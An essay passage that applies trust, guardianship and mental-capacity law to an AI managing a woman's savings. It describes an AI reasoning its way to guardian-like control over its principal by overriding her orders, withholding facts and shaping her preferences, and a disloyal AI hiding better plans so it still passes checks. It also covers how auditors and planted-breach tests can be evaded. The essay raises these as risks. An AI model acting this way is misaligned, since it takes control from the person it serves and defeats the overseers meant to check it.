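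A charity serves the public, so the attorney general, the state's chief lawyer, enforces its duties. Donors generally cannot enforce them. According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, the common law treats even a conditional gift as a complete transfer, which leaves the donor with no right to sue.

Courts that appoint guardians can also order an audit or require the guardian to buy a bond, under which an insurer compensates the ward for a breach and then tries to recover the money from the guardian.

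| Enforcer | What they need to see | What they need to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Court | The accounts, and a complaint or report that gives it a reason to look | The terms of the trust, and the expert evidence in a dispute about prudence |
| Child's representative | The accounts and the child's circumstances | What the child needs |
| Co-trustee | Decisions before they take effect | The trustee's work, nearly as well as the other trustee does |
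| Protector | Whatever the trust document lets them see | When to use a veto or find a new trustee |
| Person appointed for a pet or other purpose | The spending and its results | What the purpose requires |
| Attorney general | The charity's filings, and complaints from the public | Whether the money went to the charitable purpose |
| Bond insurer | Proof of the breach and the loss | How likely such losses are, in order to set a price |
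| Auditor | Statements and invoices from outsiders | Accounting |

Most of these people don't need to match the trustee's skill, since anyone can see whether a dog is well fed. A co-trustee has a much harder job, and a human sharing the post with a superhuman AI would probably end up approving whatever it proposed. An insurer has a financial reason to judge an AI accurately, but insurers learn from claims, and a breach that nobody notices never leads to one.

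Supervision also varies in depth. The National Center for State Courts' *Detecting Exploitation by Conservators* (2018) distinguishes a review, which checks whether documents arrived on time, from an examination, which quickly checks whether they are complete and reasonable. An audit goes further and compares the accounts with bank statements and invoices. Few courts have specialist examiners or auditors, and in some courts nobody examines the accounts.

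### The record of guardianship courts

Guardianship is a good test of what happens when someone other than the beneficiary has to do the monitoring, because a court has usually found that the ward can't manage her own affairs. In 2010 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that guardians in 20 closed cases had improperly taken $5.4 million from 158 victims. GAO selected these cases and warned that its results could not be generalized to all guardians.

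Nobody knows the national rate of guardianship abuse, and GAO's *Elder Abuse* (2016) still found too little data to estimate it. Teaster, Wood and colleagues (2023), in *Environmental Scan of Guardianship Abuse and Fraud*, put the number of American guardianship cases at about 1.3 million, so GAO's 158 victims would be roughly one for every 8,000 cases. None of the state experts they consulted could collect figures on how common confirmed abuse was. Teaster, Wood and colleagues also warn that press investigations reveal serious problems without showing how widespread they are.

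There is better evidence on whether courts monitor guardians. The Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor's *Guardianship of Adults* (2025) examined 62 cases and found that guardians had filed only 74 of 260 annual reports by the due date. In half of the cases, no report was on time. The auditors counted reports as late even if they arrived within the courts' 30-day grace period, so some were only slightly late. They could not assess the whole state because Minnesota's courts lacked reliable data on who was under guardianship.

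Many of the reports that courts did receive contained little information. Some guardians described the ward's condition only as "No changes" or "happy", although the annual report was often the court's only information about the ward. In a survey, 12% of judicial officers said the reports always contained enough to tell whether a ward was getting adequate medical care, and another 51% said they often did. One judicial officer told people at hearings that the court assumes everything is fine unless it learns otherwise. The court therefore relied heavily on complaints from wards, whom it had already found unable to meet their own needs.

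Texas has reviewed far more cases. The Texas Office of Court Administration's *Guardianship Abuse, Fraud, and Exploitation Deterrence Program Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025* covers 7,590. Of the 4,669 still active, 1,569, or 34%, did not comply with reporting rules. Reviewers also found that 474 wards had died. Most of these cases came from 22 counties that the programme chose because they had done badly before, so the 34% does not represent the whole state. The previous year, the office found 16% of cases out of compliance in the seven counties it reviewed. Follow-up reviews in the worst counties found that compliance scores had improved by an average of 11%, which suggests that outside scrutiny helps.

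Missing paperwork is not theft, and a thief can file perfect paperwork. The nearest thing to a rate of suspected misuse comes from Minnesota's audits of conservators, who manage wards' money. Boyko, in *Written Testimony to the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging*, reported the results for January to October 2016:

| Auditors' finding | Share of audits |
|---|---|
| No issues | 17% |
| Minor issues | 48% |
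| Several accounting problems, but no concern about loss or misuse | 23% |
| Concern about loss, misuse, mixed funds or unapproved spending | 12% |

The 12% are concerns, not proven thefts. The auditors concentrated on new conservators, accounts due for a hearing and cases court staff had referred, so the true rate could be higher or lower. The audits also covered only one state, ten years ago. Still, we can learn more from them than from a collection of scandals, because they include guardians who did nothing wrong.

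Many of the suspicious payments were easy to recognise. One elderly man in a nursing home had paid for nail salons and women's clothes, and another ward without a driving licence had bought a pickup truck. Others took more work to identify because conservators had forged invoices, including one for a prepaid burial account that did not exist. An audit took eight hours on average.

### When enforcers see the problem and do nothing

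Enforcers may have little time for each ward, as in New York City. ProPublica reported in 2024 that 157 examiners and about a dozen judges were responsible for 17,411 wards there, or about 111 for each examiner and more than 1,400 for each judge. Annual assessments could take years, and ProPublica found that officials mostly looked at financial paperwork and rarely visited wards. Outside the city, a study of court files described by Newsday found no financial accounting in 22% of files from Nassau County and 29% of files from Suffolk County.

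Sometimes the examiner did find the problem. In 2011 a judge appointed Yvonne Murphy as guardian of a man with dementia who had more than $800,000. According to ProPublica, Murphy hired her own company to care for him, although New York law forbids this unless the court finds that nobody else is available. In 2015 an examiner reported the conflict of interest, and a court clerk underlined and starred the words. The judge then ordered a health-care provider to evaluate the services, and it found them appropriate. By the time the man died in 2019, the company had received $417,697 of his money.

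The judge had asked whether the care was good, but the law required him to ask whether anyone else could have provided it. In a neighbouring county, another judge approved one payment to Murphy's company but ordered her to disclose any future compensation from it. The payments stopped. Murphy has denied wrongdoing in court records. In 2024 a third judge barred her from serving as a guardian because of her conduct in a different case. Her career shows that an enforcer can fully understand a breach and still fail to stop it, though one guardian's record can't show how common such conduct is.

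### Charities, government accounts and silent trusts

Charities have a similar weakness. *Agency Costs and the Oversight of Charitable Organizations* attributes the failure of charity oversight to strict limits on who can sue and the difficulty of supervising managers. It proposes that charities or their founders hire independent monitors with the power to go to court. Oversight would then depend less on an attorney general, who may enforce the law selectively for political reasons, but someone would still have to choose good monitors.

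Enforcement is even harder when the trustee is the government. Under a policy dating from 1887, the United States held land in trust for individual Native Americans, leased it for grazing, logging and drilling, and collected the income for them. In 1996 Elouise Cobell, a banker and member of the Blackfeet Nation, sued on behalf of several hundred thousand account holders to get a proper statement of what the government had received and paid out. A federal judge ruled in 1999 that the government had breached its duty to provide one. In 2008 another judge concluded that a full accounting was impossible, but an appeal court held that the government still had to do the best it could with the money Congress provided.

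The parties settled in 2009 for $3.4 billion. About $1.5 billion was for account holders, and most of the rest was to buy back land whose ownership had split into tiny shares. The records were too poor for anyone to calculate how much money had gone missing, so the settlement is not a measure of the loss. It also covers only one trustee, though a very large one, so it can't be used to estimate how often trustees fail. The lesson for an AI trustee is that an outsider must keep the records from the start, because a right to accounts is little use once the information needed to prepare them is gone.

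Settlors can also weaken enforcement deliberately. In a silent trust, the trustee can withhold information from the beneficiaries and sometimes gives it to a representative instead. *Fiduciary Governance Without Beneficiaries* (Crawford, 2026) examines recent changes to Delaware trust law and argues that relying on such representatives separates a trustee's power from its accountability to beneficiaries.

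In *The Fiduciary Vacuum*, a lawyer's article for advisers to family businesses, Erskine (2026) imagines adding AI to such a trust. An outside director who owes no fiduciary duties lets an AI make the investment decisions, and the trust document protects the trustee from liability for following the director. If the AI loses the money, everyone involved can disclaim responsibility, and the beneficiaries don't know that the trust exists. Erskine believes that several states already allow this, but gives no example of it happening. A court might still require some minimum of honesty, as a Delaware court did in *McNeil v McNeil*, but only if someone knew enough to bring a complaint.

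### If no human can judge the AI

Dana couldn't tell whether her AI was right to move $80,000 into long-dated bonds. If the AI invests better than any human, a protector, an attorney general and the expert witnesses a judge relies on couldn't tell either. Making the AI a trustee would therefore shift the monitoring from Dana to other people who can't do it.

This is the most serious objection to the trust model because it undermines the reason for choosing a trust. An enforcer who could judge the AI's work could instead advise Dana while she remained the principal, and she would not need to give up her right to instruct the AI. Without such an enforcer, she would lose control of the AI and not get the supervision that is supposed to replace it.

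The guardianship record supports the objection less than it might appear to. Courts in Minnesota, Texas and New York mostly failed at tasks that required no special knowledge, such as noticing that a report was missing, a ward had died or a company belonged to the guardian. They lacked time, staff and sometimes the will to act. At eight hours each, auditing 1.3 million guardianships every year would take about 10.4 million hours, or 5,200 full-time auditors. That is an overestimate, since many guardians don't manage money, but it explains why courts audit so few guardianships.

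Software can do much of this work cheaply, so an AI trustee could be supervised better than human guardians have been. But more time and staff would not help an enforcer who can't understand what the AI did. There are three replies to this objection, and each works only under certain conditions.

### Work that is easier to check than to do

An enforcer may be able to check work that she could not have done herself, because checking a result can take far less skill than finding it, as with a mathematical proof. Suppose the AI searches thousands of combinations of sales and finds one that saves Dana $3,000 in tax. An accountant who would never have found that combination can confirm the saving in a few minutes.

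This helps only if the enforcer has a definite test to apply to the work and the AI supplies whatever the test requires. The accountant can confirm that the plan saves $3,000, but can't rule out that another plan would have saved $5,000. An AI could therefore hide a better plan from Dana and still pass the test every time.

Dana's investments mostly lack such a test, and luck can obscure their results for a long time. Suppose a poor or disloyal AI earns her one percentage point a year less than a suitable benchmark, which is about $4,000 a year on $400,000. Suppose also that luck makes the yearly difference vary with a standard deviation of five points. After *T* years, the standard error of the average difference is 5/√*T*. The one-point loss is twice the standard error when √*T* is 10, so an enforcer would need 100 years of results.

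Examining a thousand clients' accounts wouldn't necessarily solve this. If the AI buys similar bonds for every client, the accounts rise and fall together and provide little more evidence than one account.

Dana could restrict the AI to investments that are easy to check, such as low-fee funds that track a whole market. An enforcer could then compare the fees and check whether each fund followed its index. But this would leave a superhuman investor with little to do. The more of the AI's skill Dana wants to use, the less she can rely on this restriction for reassurance.

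### Conflicts and records

Another reply is that an enforcer can check loyalty without judging the quality of decisions, as courts can already do under the ban on unauthorised profits. She can find out who sold the bonds, what fee the seller charged and whether the AI's provider received any of it, even if she doesn't know whether buying them was wise.

The evidence on guardians supports this reply. An examiner with no medical expertise spotted Murphy's conflict, and in one case a simple disclosure order ended the payments. But the evidence also suggests that an enforcer with independent records and an up-to-date list of the provider's partners must still be willing to act on a conflict, even when the trustee has an expert report saying the service was excellent.

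She may not have to examine everything. If 5% of an AI's decisions involved a breach and she checked 60 at random, the chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. This assumes that she recognises every breach she looks at and that the AI can't tell which decisions she will check. The same sample would have only a 6% chance of including a single large theft among 1,000 decisions. Sampling is therefore a good way to find frequent breaches, but it is likely to miss rare, serious ones. For those, a program should check every payment, or the bank should refuse to let the AI withdraw money.

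The main weakness of this reply is that an AI can be disloyal without receiving any payment that a bank statement would show. It could favour its provider's reputation, or take less care with small accounts than with large ones. Policing conflicts would also miss an AI that is loyal but wrong. Dana would have to accept that nobody was enforcing the duty of prudence except in extreme cases, and rely on fixed limits to keep a mistake from ruining her.

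That may be an acceptable tradeoff, because policing conflicts of interest and setting limits can make the worst outcomes less likely even if nobody understands the AI's strategy. But an agent could operate under the same limits and auditor, so this reply shows only that an AI trustee could be supervised to some extent. It doesn't show that Dana needs a trustee.

### Independent AI auditors

The remaining reply is to have other AI systems audit the trustee. An AI auditor could read every trade and might understand investment as well as the trustee. It would have to be good at finding breaches, free from the provider's influence, and unlikely to miss the same things as the trustee or the other auditors.

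Shared mistakes matter more than the number of auditors. Suppose each of three auditors misses 30% of breaches. If their mistakes are independent, only 2.7% of breaches (0.3³) will go unnoticed by all three. Now suppose none of them can see a certain kind of breach, which makes up 20% of the total, and each misses 12.5% of the rest. Each still misses 30% overall, but about 20% of breaches now go unnoticed by all three. Adding a hundred more auditors with the same blind spot would hardly change that figure. Current AI reviewers seem to share some blind spots, particularly for things a document leaves out.

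Someone also has to check the auditors, but people can test an auditor without being able to do its job. An enforcer can plant a hidden commission in a set of invented accounts and see whether the auditor reports it. She knows what the auditor should find, and planting a breach is usually easier than finding one. The test is informative only if the planted breaches resemble those a very capable trustee would attempt, and if the auditor can't tell the test from a real audit.

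The provider shouldn't choose or pay the auditor, for the same reason that Murphy shouldn't have assessed her own company's care. *Agency Costs and the Oversight of Charitable Organizations* proposes hiring monitors for charities in a competitive market. This approach helps if customers can tell good monitors from bad ones, and published results from planted breaches could let them do so. If customers can't tell, providers might prefer whichever auditor complained least.

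Finally, a human must decide what to do with the auditor's report. If an AI auditor objects to the bonds for reasons no judge can follow, the judge could still freeze further purchases for a month or move the money into an ordinary index fund, because these precautions would cause little harm if the auditor turned out to be wrong. Making the provider pay $1 million in damages on the basis of an argument the judge didn't understand would be much harder to justify. AI auditors could therefore help courts prevent losses before they could help courts punish anyone, so trust law would lose some of the deterrence it relies on. It would lose less if the auditor pointed to something a person could confirm, such as an undisclosed payment.

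Even a good system of auditors should leave Dana able to complain. In Murphy's cases, a daughter, a sister and a member of one ward's church suspected that something was wrong. One Minnesota judicial officer observed that wards who have no family or friends, or who can't speak, are very vulnerable because the court depends on complaints. Dana might not understand the bonds, but she would notice if the trust stopped paying her rent. If the trustee has to keep her informed and she can demand an audit, she can report a problem without having to diagnose it.

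## When the law treats a person as unable to decide

Dana can be the beneficiary of a trust even if no one doubts her judgment. Many competent adults receive money from trusts they can't control because a parent or grandparent set them up that way. But an adult usually becomes a ward only after a judge has found that she can't make certain decisions for herself. An AI that overruled people simply because it knew more would be treating ordinary ignorance as that kind of inability, which capacity law mostly doesn't do.

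### How guardianship begins

In England and Wales, section 1 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* presumes that Dana has capacity, so anyone who disagrees has to prove it. Before treating her as unable to decide, they must take all practicable steps to help her decide. They also can't treat her as incapable merely because her decision is unwise.

Under section 2, the inability must come from an impairment or disturbance in the way her mind or brain works. Coventry City Council's *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a guide for residents, lists illness, disability, drugs and alcohol as possible causes, and contrasts them with the trouble everyone sometimes has making decisions.

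Under section 3, Dana can't make a decision if she is unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate her choice. Failing any one of these is enough. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* call this a "functional" test because it looks at how a person decides. Dana understands the information if she can follow a suitably simple explanation, with pictures if necessary, and she needs to remember it only long enough to choose. A man with dementia might therefore be able to decide at lunch whether to sell his car, even if he forgets the conversation by evening. The Act applies the test to one decision at a time, so he might be unable to manage a share portfolio on the same day.

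Officials cannot use the presumption of capacity to avoid asking whether a person has it. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, presumptions and doubts* (2026) discusses *TDB v London Borough of Haringey*, in which a council had assessed a man's care needs without assessing his capacity. A judge accepted this because the law presumed that the man had capacity. In 2026 the Court of Appeal disagreed and held that whenever there is reason for doubt, a qualified professional must assess capacity before the council finishes assessing the person's needs. Lord Justice Baker accepted that this might mean more work and expense for councils.

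If someone lacks capacity to manage money, the Court of Protection can make a particular decision itself or appoint a deputy to make several. Under the Act, the court should prefer to make the single decision itself, and should keep any deputy's powers as narrow and brief as practicable.

American rules vary by state. In 2017 the Uniform Law Commission, which also produced the *Uniform Trust Code*, approved a model law, the Uniform Guardianship, Conservatorship, and Other Protective Arrangements Act. It is law only in states that adopt it. Maine had already done so when Washington was considering its own version, according to the Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report*.

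Under the uniform act, a judge can appoint a conservator for Dana's money only on clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the English one of more likely than not. The evidence must show that she can't manage her property because she has limited ability to take in and evaluate information, or to make or communicate decisions. It must also show that she needs a conservator to prevent harm or serious waste, or to provide for her support, and that nothing less restrictive would meet her needs. The judge has to consider whether she could manage with help from other people or from technology.

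Dana could answer all this at a hearing. According to the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *New uniform law expands protections in adult guardianship proceedings* (2017), states that adopt the act can have courts appoint a lawyer either when she asks for one or in every case. Either way, the lawyer must argue for what she wants, as far as the lawyer can find out. Otherwise, everyone in the courtroom might be arguing about what was good for her, with nobody arguing for what she wanted.

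The act also encourages judges to grant limited powers. According to the US National Center on Elder Abuse (NCEA), the act supplies a model order to make this easier. A judge could put a conservator in charge of Dana's investments and leave her in control of her salary and current account. To grant full powers, the judge has to explain why limited ones wouldn't be enough.

### How it ends, and the case of Britney Spears

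Guardianship should end when the reason for it does. An English deputy can't make a decision for someone if he has reasonable grounds to believe she can make it herself. Under the uniform act, a guardian or conservator reports to the court every year. If a letter from the ward gives the court good reason to think she no longer needs a guardian or conservator, the court must hold a hearing. Once she has produced some evidence of this, the court must restore her rights unless someone proves that the grounds for guardianship still exist. These are good rules, but they depend on courts that often fail to read the annual reports.

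Britney Spears's case shows how long a court can keep an adult under a conservatorship while she does a demanding job. In February 2008, when Spears was 26 and had been in hospital twice in a month for psychiatric evaluation, a Los Angeles court gave her father control of her personal life. He and a lawyer, Andrew Wallet, took control of her money. Over the next ten years she released four albums, judged a television talent show and performed about 250 concerts in Las Vegas.

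Her earnings did not prove that she had capacity. California allows a conservatorship of a person's money if they are substantially unable to manage it or to resist fraud or undue influence, and that could be true of a brilliant performer. The medical evidence was sealed, so outsiders can't tell whether the original decision was right. Her father maintained that the conservatorship had rescued her finances and protected her from people who were exploiting her.

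Spears had difficulty leaving the conservatorship partly because she couldn't choose her own lawyer. In 2008 the court had found her incapable of hiring one and appointed one for her. The *New York Times* later reported that in 2016 she had told a court investigator that the conservatorship had become oppressive. The investigator recommended keeping it but also wanted a path towards independence. In June 2021 Spears told the judge that she had not known she could ask for it to end. The court let her hire her own lawyer in July and suspended her father in September. In November it ended the conservatorship without requiring a new psychiatric assessment.

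The conservatorship had lasted thirteen years, and it ended four months after she got her own lawyer. One case can't show how often this happens, and few wards have her money or millions of fans watching the court. But it shows a problem that has little to do with fame. If a ward does badly, people conclude she needs a guardian, and if she does well, they conclude the guardian is doing a good job. Dana's savings might grow for ten years under an AI conservator, and the growth would be no evidence about whether she could have managed them herself.

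### A generous ward who can no longer afford it

A guardian also needs a standard for making the ward's decisions. Under the best interests standard, the guardian chooses what is good for the ward, and under substituted judgment, what the ward would have chosen.

Suppose Walter is 84 and has dementia. For 40 years he gave his church $12,000 a year. He has $150,000 left, and his nursing home costs $30,000 a year more than his income. His savings will last five years if the gifts stop, but only about three years and seven months if they continue.

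Section 4 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires a decision-maker assessing Walter's best interests to consider more than his comfort, including his past and present wishes, the beliefs and values that would probably influence him, and the views of people close to him. A guardian who thought only about his comfort would stop the gifts, but an English deputy might reasonably keep up a gift of $500 a year, because giving to the church has been important to Walter all his life and he may still enjoy it.

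Substituted judgment seems to favour the full $12,000, but that depends on why Walter gave. Perhaps he regarded the gift as a debt to God and would have moved to a cheaper home to keep paying it. Or perhaps he gave what he could spare and would stop now. If he could always afford the money, his bank records can't show which is true, because he would have written the same cheques either way.

People are not very good at making these guesses. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed studies that asked relatives and other representatives to predict which medical treatment a patient would want, and found that they were right 68% of the time. An AI that had read all of Walter's letters might do better, but it would still be using the habits he had when he was well off to predict what he would choose when poor.

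The uniform act combines the two standards. A conservator should do what the adult would have done, unless that would use up money the adult needs for his well-being or otherwise harm him unreasonably. The conservator also needs the court's approval for any gift of more than trivial value. So even if everyone agreed that Walter would have kept giving, his conservator probably couldn't pay the full amount.

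This takes away a freedom that Walter used to have, since a competent man may give away so much that he becomes poor. But there is good reason for it, because a guardian who could impoverish a ward by citing what the ward would have wanted could very easily abuse that power, particularly if the guardian belonged to the same church. An AI's prediction of Dana's wishes would deserve similar suspicion if it favoured the AI's provider.

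### The case for support instead of substitution

Many disability advocates think both standards are wrong, because somebody else makes the decision either way. Article 12 of the UN's disability convention says that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with everyone else. *General comment No. 1 (2014)*, from the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, interprets this radically. It separates mental capacity, a person's skill at making decisions, from legal capacity, the right to hold rights and to act on them. The committee says that a lack of skill can never justify taking away legal capacity.

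That rules out the functional test in section 3. The committee objects that governments apply such tests only to disabled people, and that the tests depend on measuring the inner workings of a mind more accurately than anyone can. It tells governments to abolish guardianship, and says that offering support alongside it is not enough. General comments are influential but do not bind national courts, and England and the United States have kept their tests. The committee has not softened its position, and in 2025 it told North Korea to abolish guardianship (International Disability Alliance, 2025).

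The committee wants supported decision-making to replace guardianship. The person chooses people she trusts to explain her options or help her communicate, and her own decision has legal effect. Banks might have to provide information she can understand. She keeps the right to take risks and make mistakes, with safeguards against supporters who threaten, deceive or manipulate her. While Walter's dementia was still mild, his niece could have explained how long his savings would last, and he could then have decided about the church.

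The usual reply is that some people can't express any will. If Walter is unconscious, somebody else has to decide whether surgeons should operate. In such cases the committee calls for the "best interpretation of will and preferences". If the person could once speak for himself, this is hard to distinguish in practice from substituted judgment, since someone else still works out what he would want and acts on it. The standard gives even less guidance about someone who has never been able to communicate a preference. It is also unclear what to do when a person's wishes conflict. For example, a man might ask his family, while he is well, to stop him from giving away his house, and then want to give it away during a manic episode.

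The committee answers part of this by recommending that people record their wishes in advance, but that helps only those who did. The committee's case is much stronger for the many wards who could decide with help than for the few who can't communicate at all.

There is little evidence on how well supported decision-making works. Kohn, Blumenthal and Campbell (2013), in *Supported Decision-Making: A Viable Alternative to Guardianship?*, found too little research to say whether it gave people more control, and warned that it might let supporters steer them without accountability. In a later pilot in Massachusetts, nine adults with intellectual or developmental disabilities used supporters. The evaluators reported that the participants became more confident, and found no sign of abuse. A pilot this small, with no comparison group, can show that the arrangement is workable but not that it works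 better than guardianship.

Advance planning has better evidence behind it. Tinland, Loubière and colleagues (2022) ran a French trial with 394 people with serious mental illness, and offered some of them help from a trained fellow patient in writing down their wishes for a future crisis. Over the next year, 27% of those offered the help were admitted to hospital by force, compared with 40% of the others. The trial did not measure whether people made better decisions about money or anything else.

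### Consent from people who lack capacity

In June 2026 the UK Supreme Court gave more weight to the wishes of people who fail the capacity test. The Department of Health and Social Care explains the change in its guidance, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026). Under a 2014 decision known as *Cheshire West*, someone who couldn't consent to her care was deprived of her liberty if she was under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave, however content she was. The Court has now held that she may validly consent to her confinement if she is aware of her surroundings, has a basic understanding of them and can express that she is happy there. If there is serious doubt, nobody may conclude that she has consented.

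This respects her feelings, but it may also leave her with less protection. The International Bar Association's *UK Supreme Court judgment prompts alarm and concern for vulnerable people* reports that disability charities were alarmed. Previously, a person found to be deprived of her liberty got two independent assessors, a representative and a way to challenge the arrangement in court. A resident whose contentment counts as consent may now get none of these. The guidance warns staff not to mistake compliance for consent. The same warning would be sensible for AI, since a person who never objects to a persuasive system may have stopped thinking about its advice.

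In *The Separate Grounds of Competence*, Bromwich and Millum (2026) give a philosophical account that fits this middle position. They argue that competence consists of two rights that people usually treat as one. The first is the power to give consent, which requires only that a person be capable of valuing things. The second is a claim against others interfering with her for her own good, which has the more demanding requirement that she be capable of taking responsibility for what she does.

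Their example is Medhi, a blood donor with moderate dementia who takes pride in helping others. He can validly consent to giving blood, and since it does him no harm, nobody has a reason to stop him. He can also consent to an early trial of a cancer drug, but he is convinced the drug will cure him, although the trial is only meant to find out what it does to the body. Because he can't take responsibility for that choice, somebody else should help decide whether it is good for him. On this view, a person can lose protection against paternalism while their wishes still carry moral and legal weight.

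### Whether Dana lacks capacity

Now suppose Dana orders her AI to sell her shares, and it tells her that its forecast of a recovery depends on thousands of small patterns in prices and lending. No explanation she could follow would be accurate. She can't check the forecast, and she repeats the order.

Under section 3 she has to understand the relevant information, including the reasonably foreseeable consequences of each choice. She knows that if she sells, she will miss any recovery, and that if she doesn't, the shares may fall further. She also knows that she is retiring in three years, that the AI has a better record than any human investor, and that it advises against her choice. The patterns behind the forecast are the AI's reasons for its advice, and she can understand what might happen to her money without following them, just as patients routinely consent to operations without being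 able to follow the surgeon's reasoning.

They can refuse operations too. In *Re C* (1994), a man with paranoid schizophrenia in a secure hospital had gangrene in his foot. A surgeon put his chance of survival without amputation at 15%. The man refused the operation, and the judge upheld his refusal because he understood the advice and had weighed it, even though he had delusions and knew far less about gangrene than the surgeon. He survived and kept his foot. The ruling would have been right even if the man had died, because the judge only had to determine whether he was able to decide.

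Dana is most likely to fail the weighing part of the test. In *Re MB* (1997), a pregnant woman agreed to a caesarean but refused the anaesthetic because she was terrified of needles. The Court of Appeal held that her panic had temporarily taken away her capacity. If Dana were so frightened by the market that she couldn't think about anything the AI told her, she might also lack capacity for an hour or two. Ordinary fear of losing money would not be enough, since it is a good reason to sell shares. Delaying the sale until the next morning would deal with most panics without anyone having to declare her incapable.

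Section 2 is a further obstacle to treating Dana as incapable. Even if she couldn't understand the choice at all, the cause would be the difficulty of the subject, not an impairment of her mind. The American uniform act gives her less protection here because it doesn't require a diagnosis. Its test is whether a limitation in her ability to evaluate information leaves her unable to manage her property. But the act compares her abilities with what managing her property requires, so being limited compared with a superhuman AI, as every human is, wouldn't be enough. She has managed her savings for decades. The judge would also have to consider whether she could cope with the help of technology, so a good AI adviser would be a reason not to appoint a guardian.

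Estlund (2019), in *Epistocratic Paternalism*, makes the same distinction in moral terms. Interference can be justified when a person falls below some threshold of competence and someone else would avoid serious mistakes. Above that threshold, being the better decider doesn't entitle anyone to take over. Bromwich and Millum's account helps explain how Dana can be above it. They say a responsible person must be able to understand the relevant information "or the implications of their ignorance". Dana understands that she can't evaluate the forecast and might be throwing away a good investment, so she can take responsibility for that risk.

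Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argue that the more harm a choice is likely to do, the more ability a person needs to make it for herself. If so, Dana might be competent to follow the AI's advice but incompetent to reject it, because the AI predicts that rejecting it would do her great harm. Bromwich and Millum find this odd, since someone who is only allowed to agree is hardly making a decision. They also point out that a riskier decision isn't always a harder one. A woman with a mild cognitive impairment may easily understand that an operation will save her life, yet be unable to weigh up an optional X-ray that matters much less.

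Their objection is especially strong when the adviser is the one estimating the harm. An AI that was sure of its forecast would rate every serious disagreement as dangerous, so Dana would lose her right to decide whenever she seriously disagreed with it. Buchanan and Brock's rule works better for deciding how carefully to check her capacity. A bank could reasonably spend longer checking that she understands a $400,000 sale than a $40 one.

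The threshold could also rise while Dana's abilities stayed the same. The philosopher Daniel Wikler, in a chapter cited by *Enhancement and Civic Virtue*, asked whether civil liberties depend on people having roughly equal mental ability. Whether a person can manage her affairs depends partly on how hard her society makes everyday tasks. If AI systems came to write most contracts and investment products for other AI systems to read, an ordinary adult might be unable to manage her savings alone, and so might meet the uniform act's description of someone who needs a conservator. Legislators could prevent much of this by requiring banks to keep offering products that people can understand. That would be fairer than treating Dana as incapable because companies had stopped designing products for her.

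## The AI as guardian and the human as ward

Dana has capacity, so no court should make an AI her guardian merely because it understands bonds better than she does. But an AI could gain a guardian's powers without going to court. It could start as her trustee and reason its way there:

1. Dana can't follow the AI's reasons for its decisions.
2. Her instructions are therefore a poor guide to her interests.
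3. The AI should therefore serve her interests and not her instructions.
4. Somebody has to say what her interests are, and the AI is the best judge of that too.
5. The AI should therefore decide what to tell her and which of her instructions count.

An AI that accepted all this would treat Dana as a ward, and she would have had no hearing and no lawyer.

A trust model requires only part of this reasoning. It starts from the fact that Dana can't follow what the AI is doing, and it frees the AI from her orders about the trust's property, but it doesn't require the AI to treat her instructions as worthless. Dana may be a poor judge of bond prices and still know things the AI doesn't, such as that she has promised her daughter a house deposit.

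A trustee also does not have to decide what is good for the beneficiary, because the settlor can do that in advance. Suppose the settlor instructs the AI, in the trust document, to pay Dana $20,000 a year, keep 30% of the fund in short-dated government bonds and preserve what it can for her daughter. The AI needs no theory of what makes Dana's life go well. Trust law limits the AI's control over what Dana hears, because a trustee must keep accounts and give beneficiaries the material facts.

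However, precise terms go out of date. If prices rise by 3% a year, $20,000 will buy only what about $11,700 buys today by the time Dana is 80. The settlor could instead tell the AI to pay whatever Dana needs for her comfort, but then the AI has to decide whether a flight to visit her sister counts. It also has to decide which facts are material. Fixed terms can stop a trustee from becoming a guardian only if somebody other than the AI settles disputes about what the terms mean. A judge could do this fairly well, since deciding whether a visit to a sister is a comfort takes no investment skill.

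### Paternalism

Philosophers call it paternalism when someone interferes with a person for her own good. Under Gerald Dworkin's conditions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, the paternalist interferes with another person's liberty or autonomy, does so without her consent, and does so only because he believes it will improve her welfare or promote her interests or values.

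An AI guardian that cancelled Dana's holiday to protect her savings would meet all three. An AI trustee might not, because if Dana set up the trust herself, she agreed in advance that it could refuse her orders. Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, argues that consent removes the charge of paternalism, and gives the example of psychiatric patients who agree beforehand to forced treatment in a crisis.

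If Dana's father set up the trust, she never consented to it. But Dworkin describes a father who doubts one daughter's financial sense and leaves her share to another child, to use for her benefit. The daughter had no claim to the money, so her father does not seem to have interfered with her liberty. Neither consent to the trust nor the lack of a claim to its money would justify an AI that went on to control Dana's salary or choose what news she heard, because nobody had given it those powers.

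Seana Shiffrin's influential definition of paternalism focuses on judgment instead of welfare. *What's Special About the Insult of Paternalism?* (Fox 2019) explains that, on this definition, a person acts paternalistically when she substitutes her own judgment or agency for someone else's, in a matter that is legitimately the other's to control, because she considers her own superior. She need not be trying to help. Fox objects that this covers too much. If a philosopher interrupts a bungling questioner at a conference and asks his question better, she insults him, but it seems odd to call her paternalistic if she only wanted to hear the answer. Fox thinks a paternalist must act out of concern for the other person, and that this concern partly excuses the interference if it turns out to be wrong.

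On Fox's account, an AI that cares about nobody can't be paternalistic or claim the excuse. Shiffrin's definition is more useful for overseeing AI, because Dana can often tell that the AI has replaced her decision with its own even when she doesn't know whether it cares about her.

Paternalists also disagree about how far they may go. In an example from John Stuart Mill, a man is about to cross a damaged bridge and nobody can warn him in a language he understands. A soft paternalist would stop him only in order to find out whether he knows about the danger. A hard paternalist might stop him even if he knows. Dana's AI would be a soft paternalist if it delayed her sale until she understood its warning, then went ahead with the sale.

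Another disagreement is about people's goals. A weak paternalist interferes only when people choose means that will defeat their own goals, while a strong paternalist also corrects the goals. An AI trustee that keeps Dana's shares because selling would ruin the retirement she wants is a weak paternalist, since it overrides her choice but accepts her goals. It becomes a strong paternalist if it decides that she should want a longer retirement and a smaller gift to her daughter.

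### Overriding, withholding and shaping

So far the AI has got its way by refusing an order. It could also withhold information, for example by not telling Dana that the market has fallen. Or it could shape her preferences by spending ten years describing nervous investors as foolish, until she no longer wants to sell.

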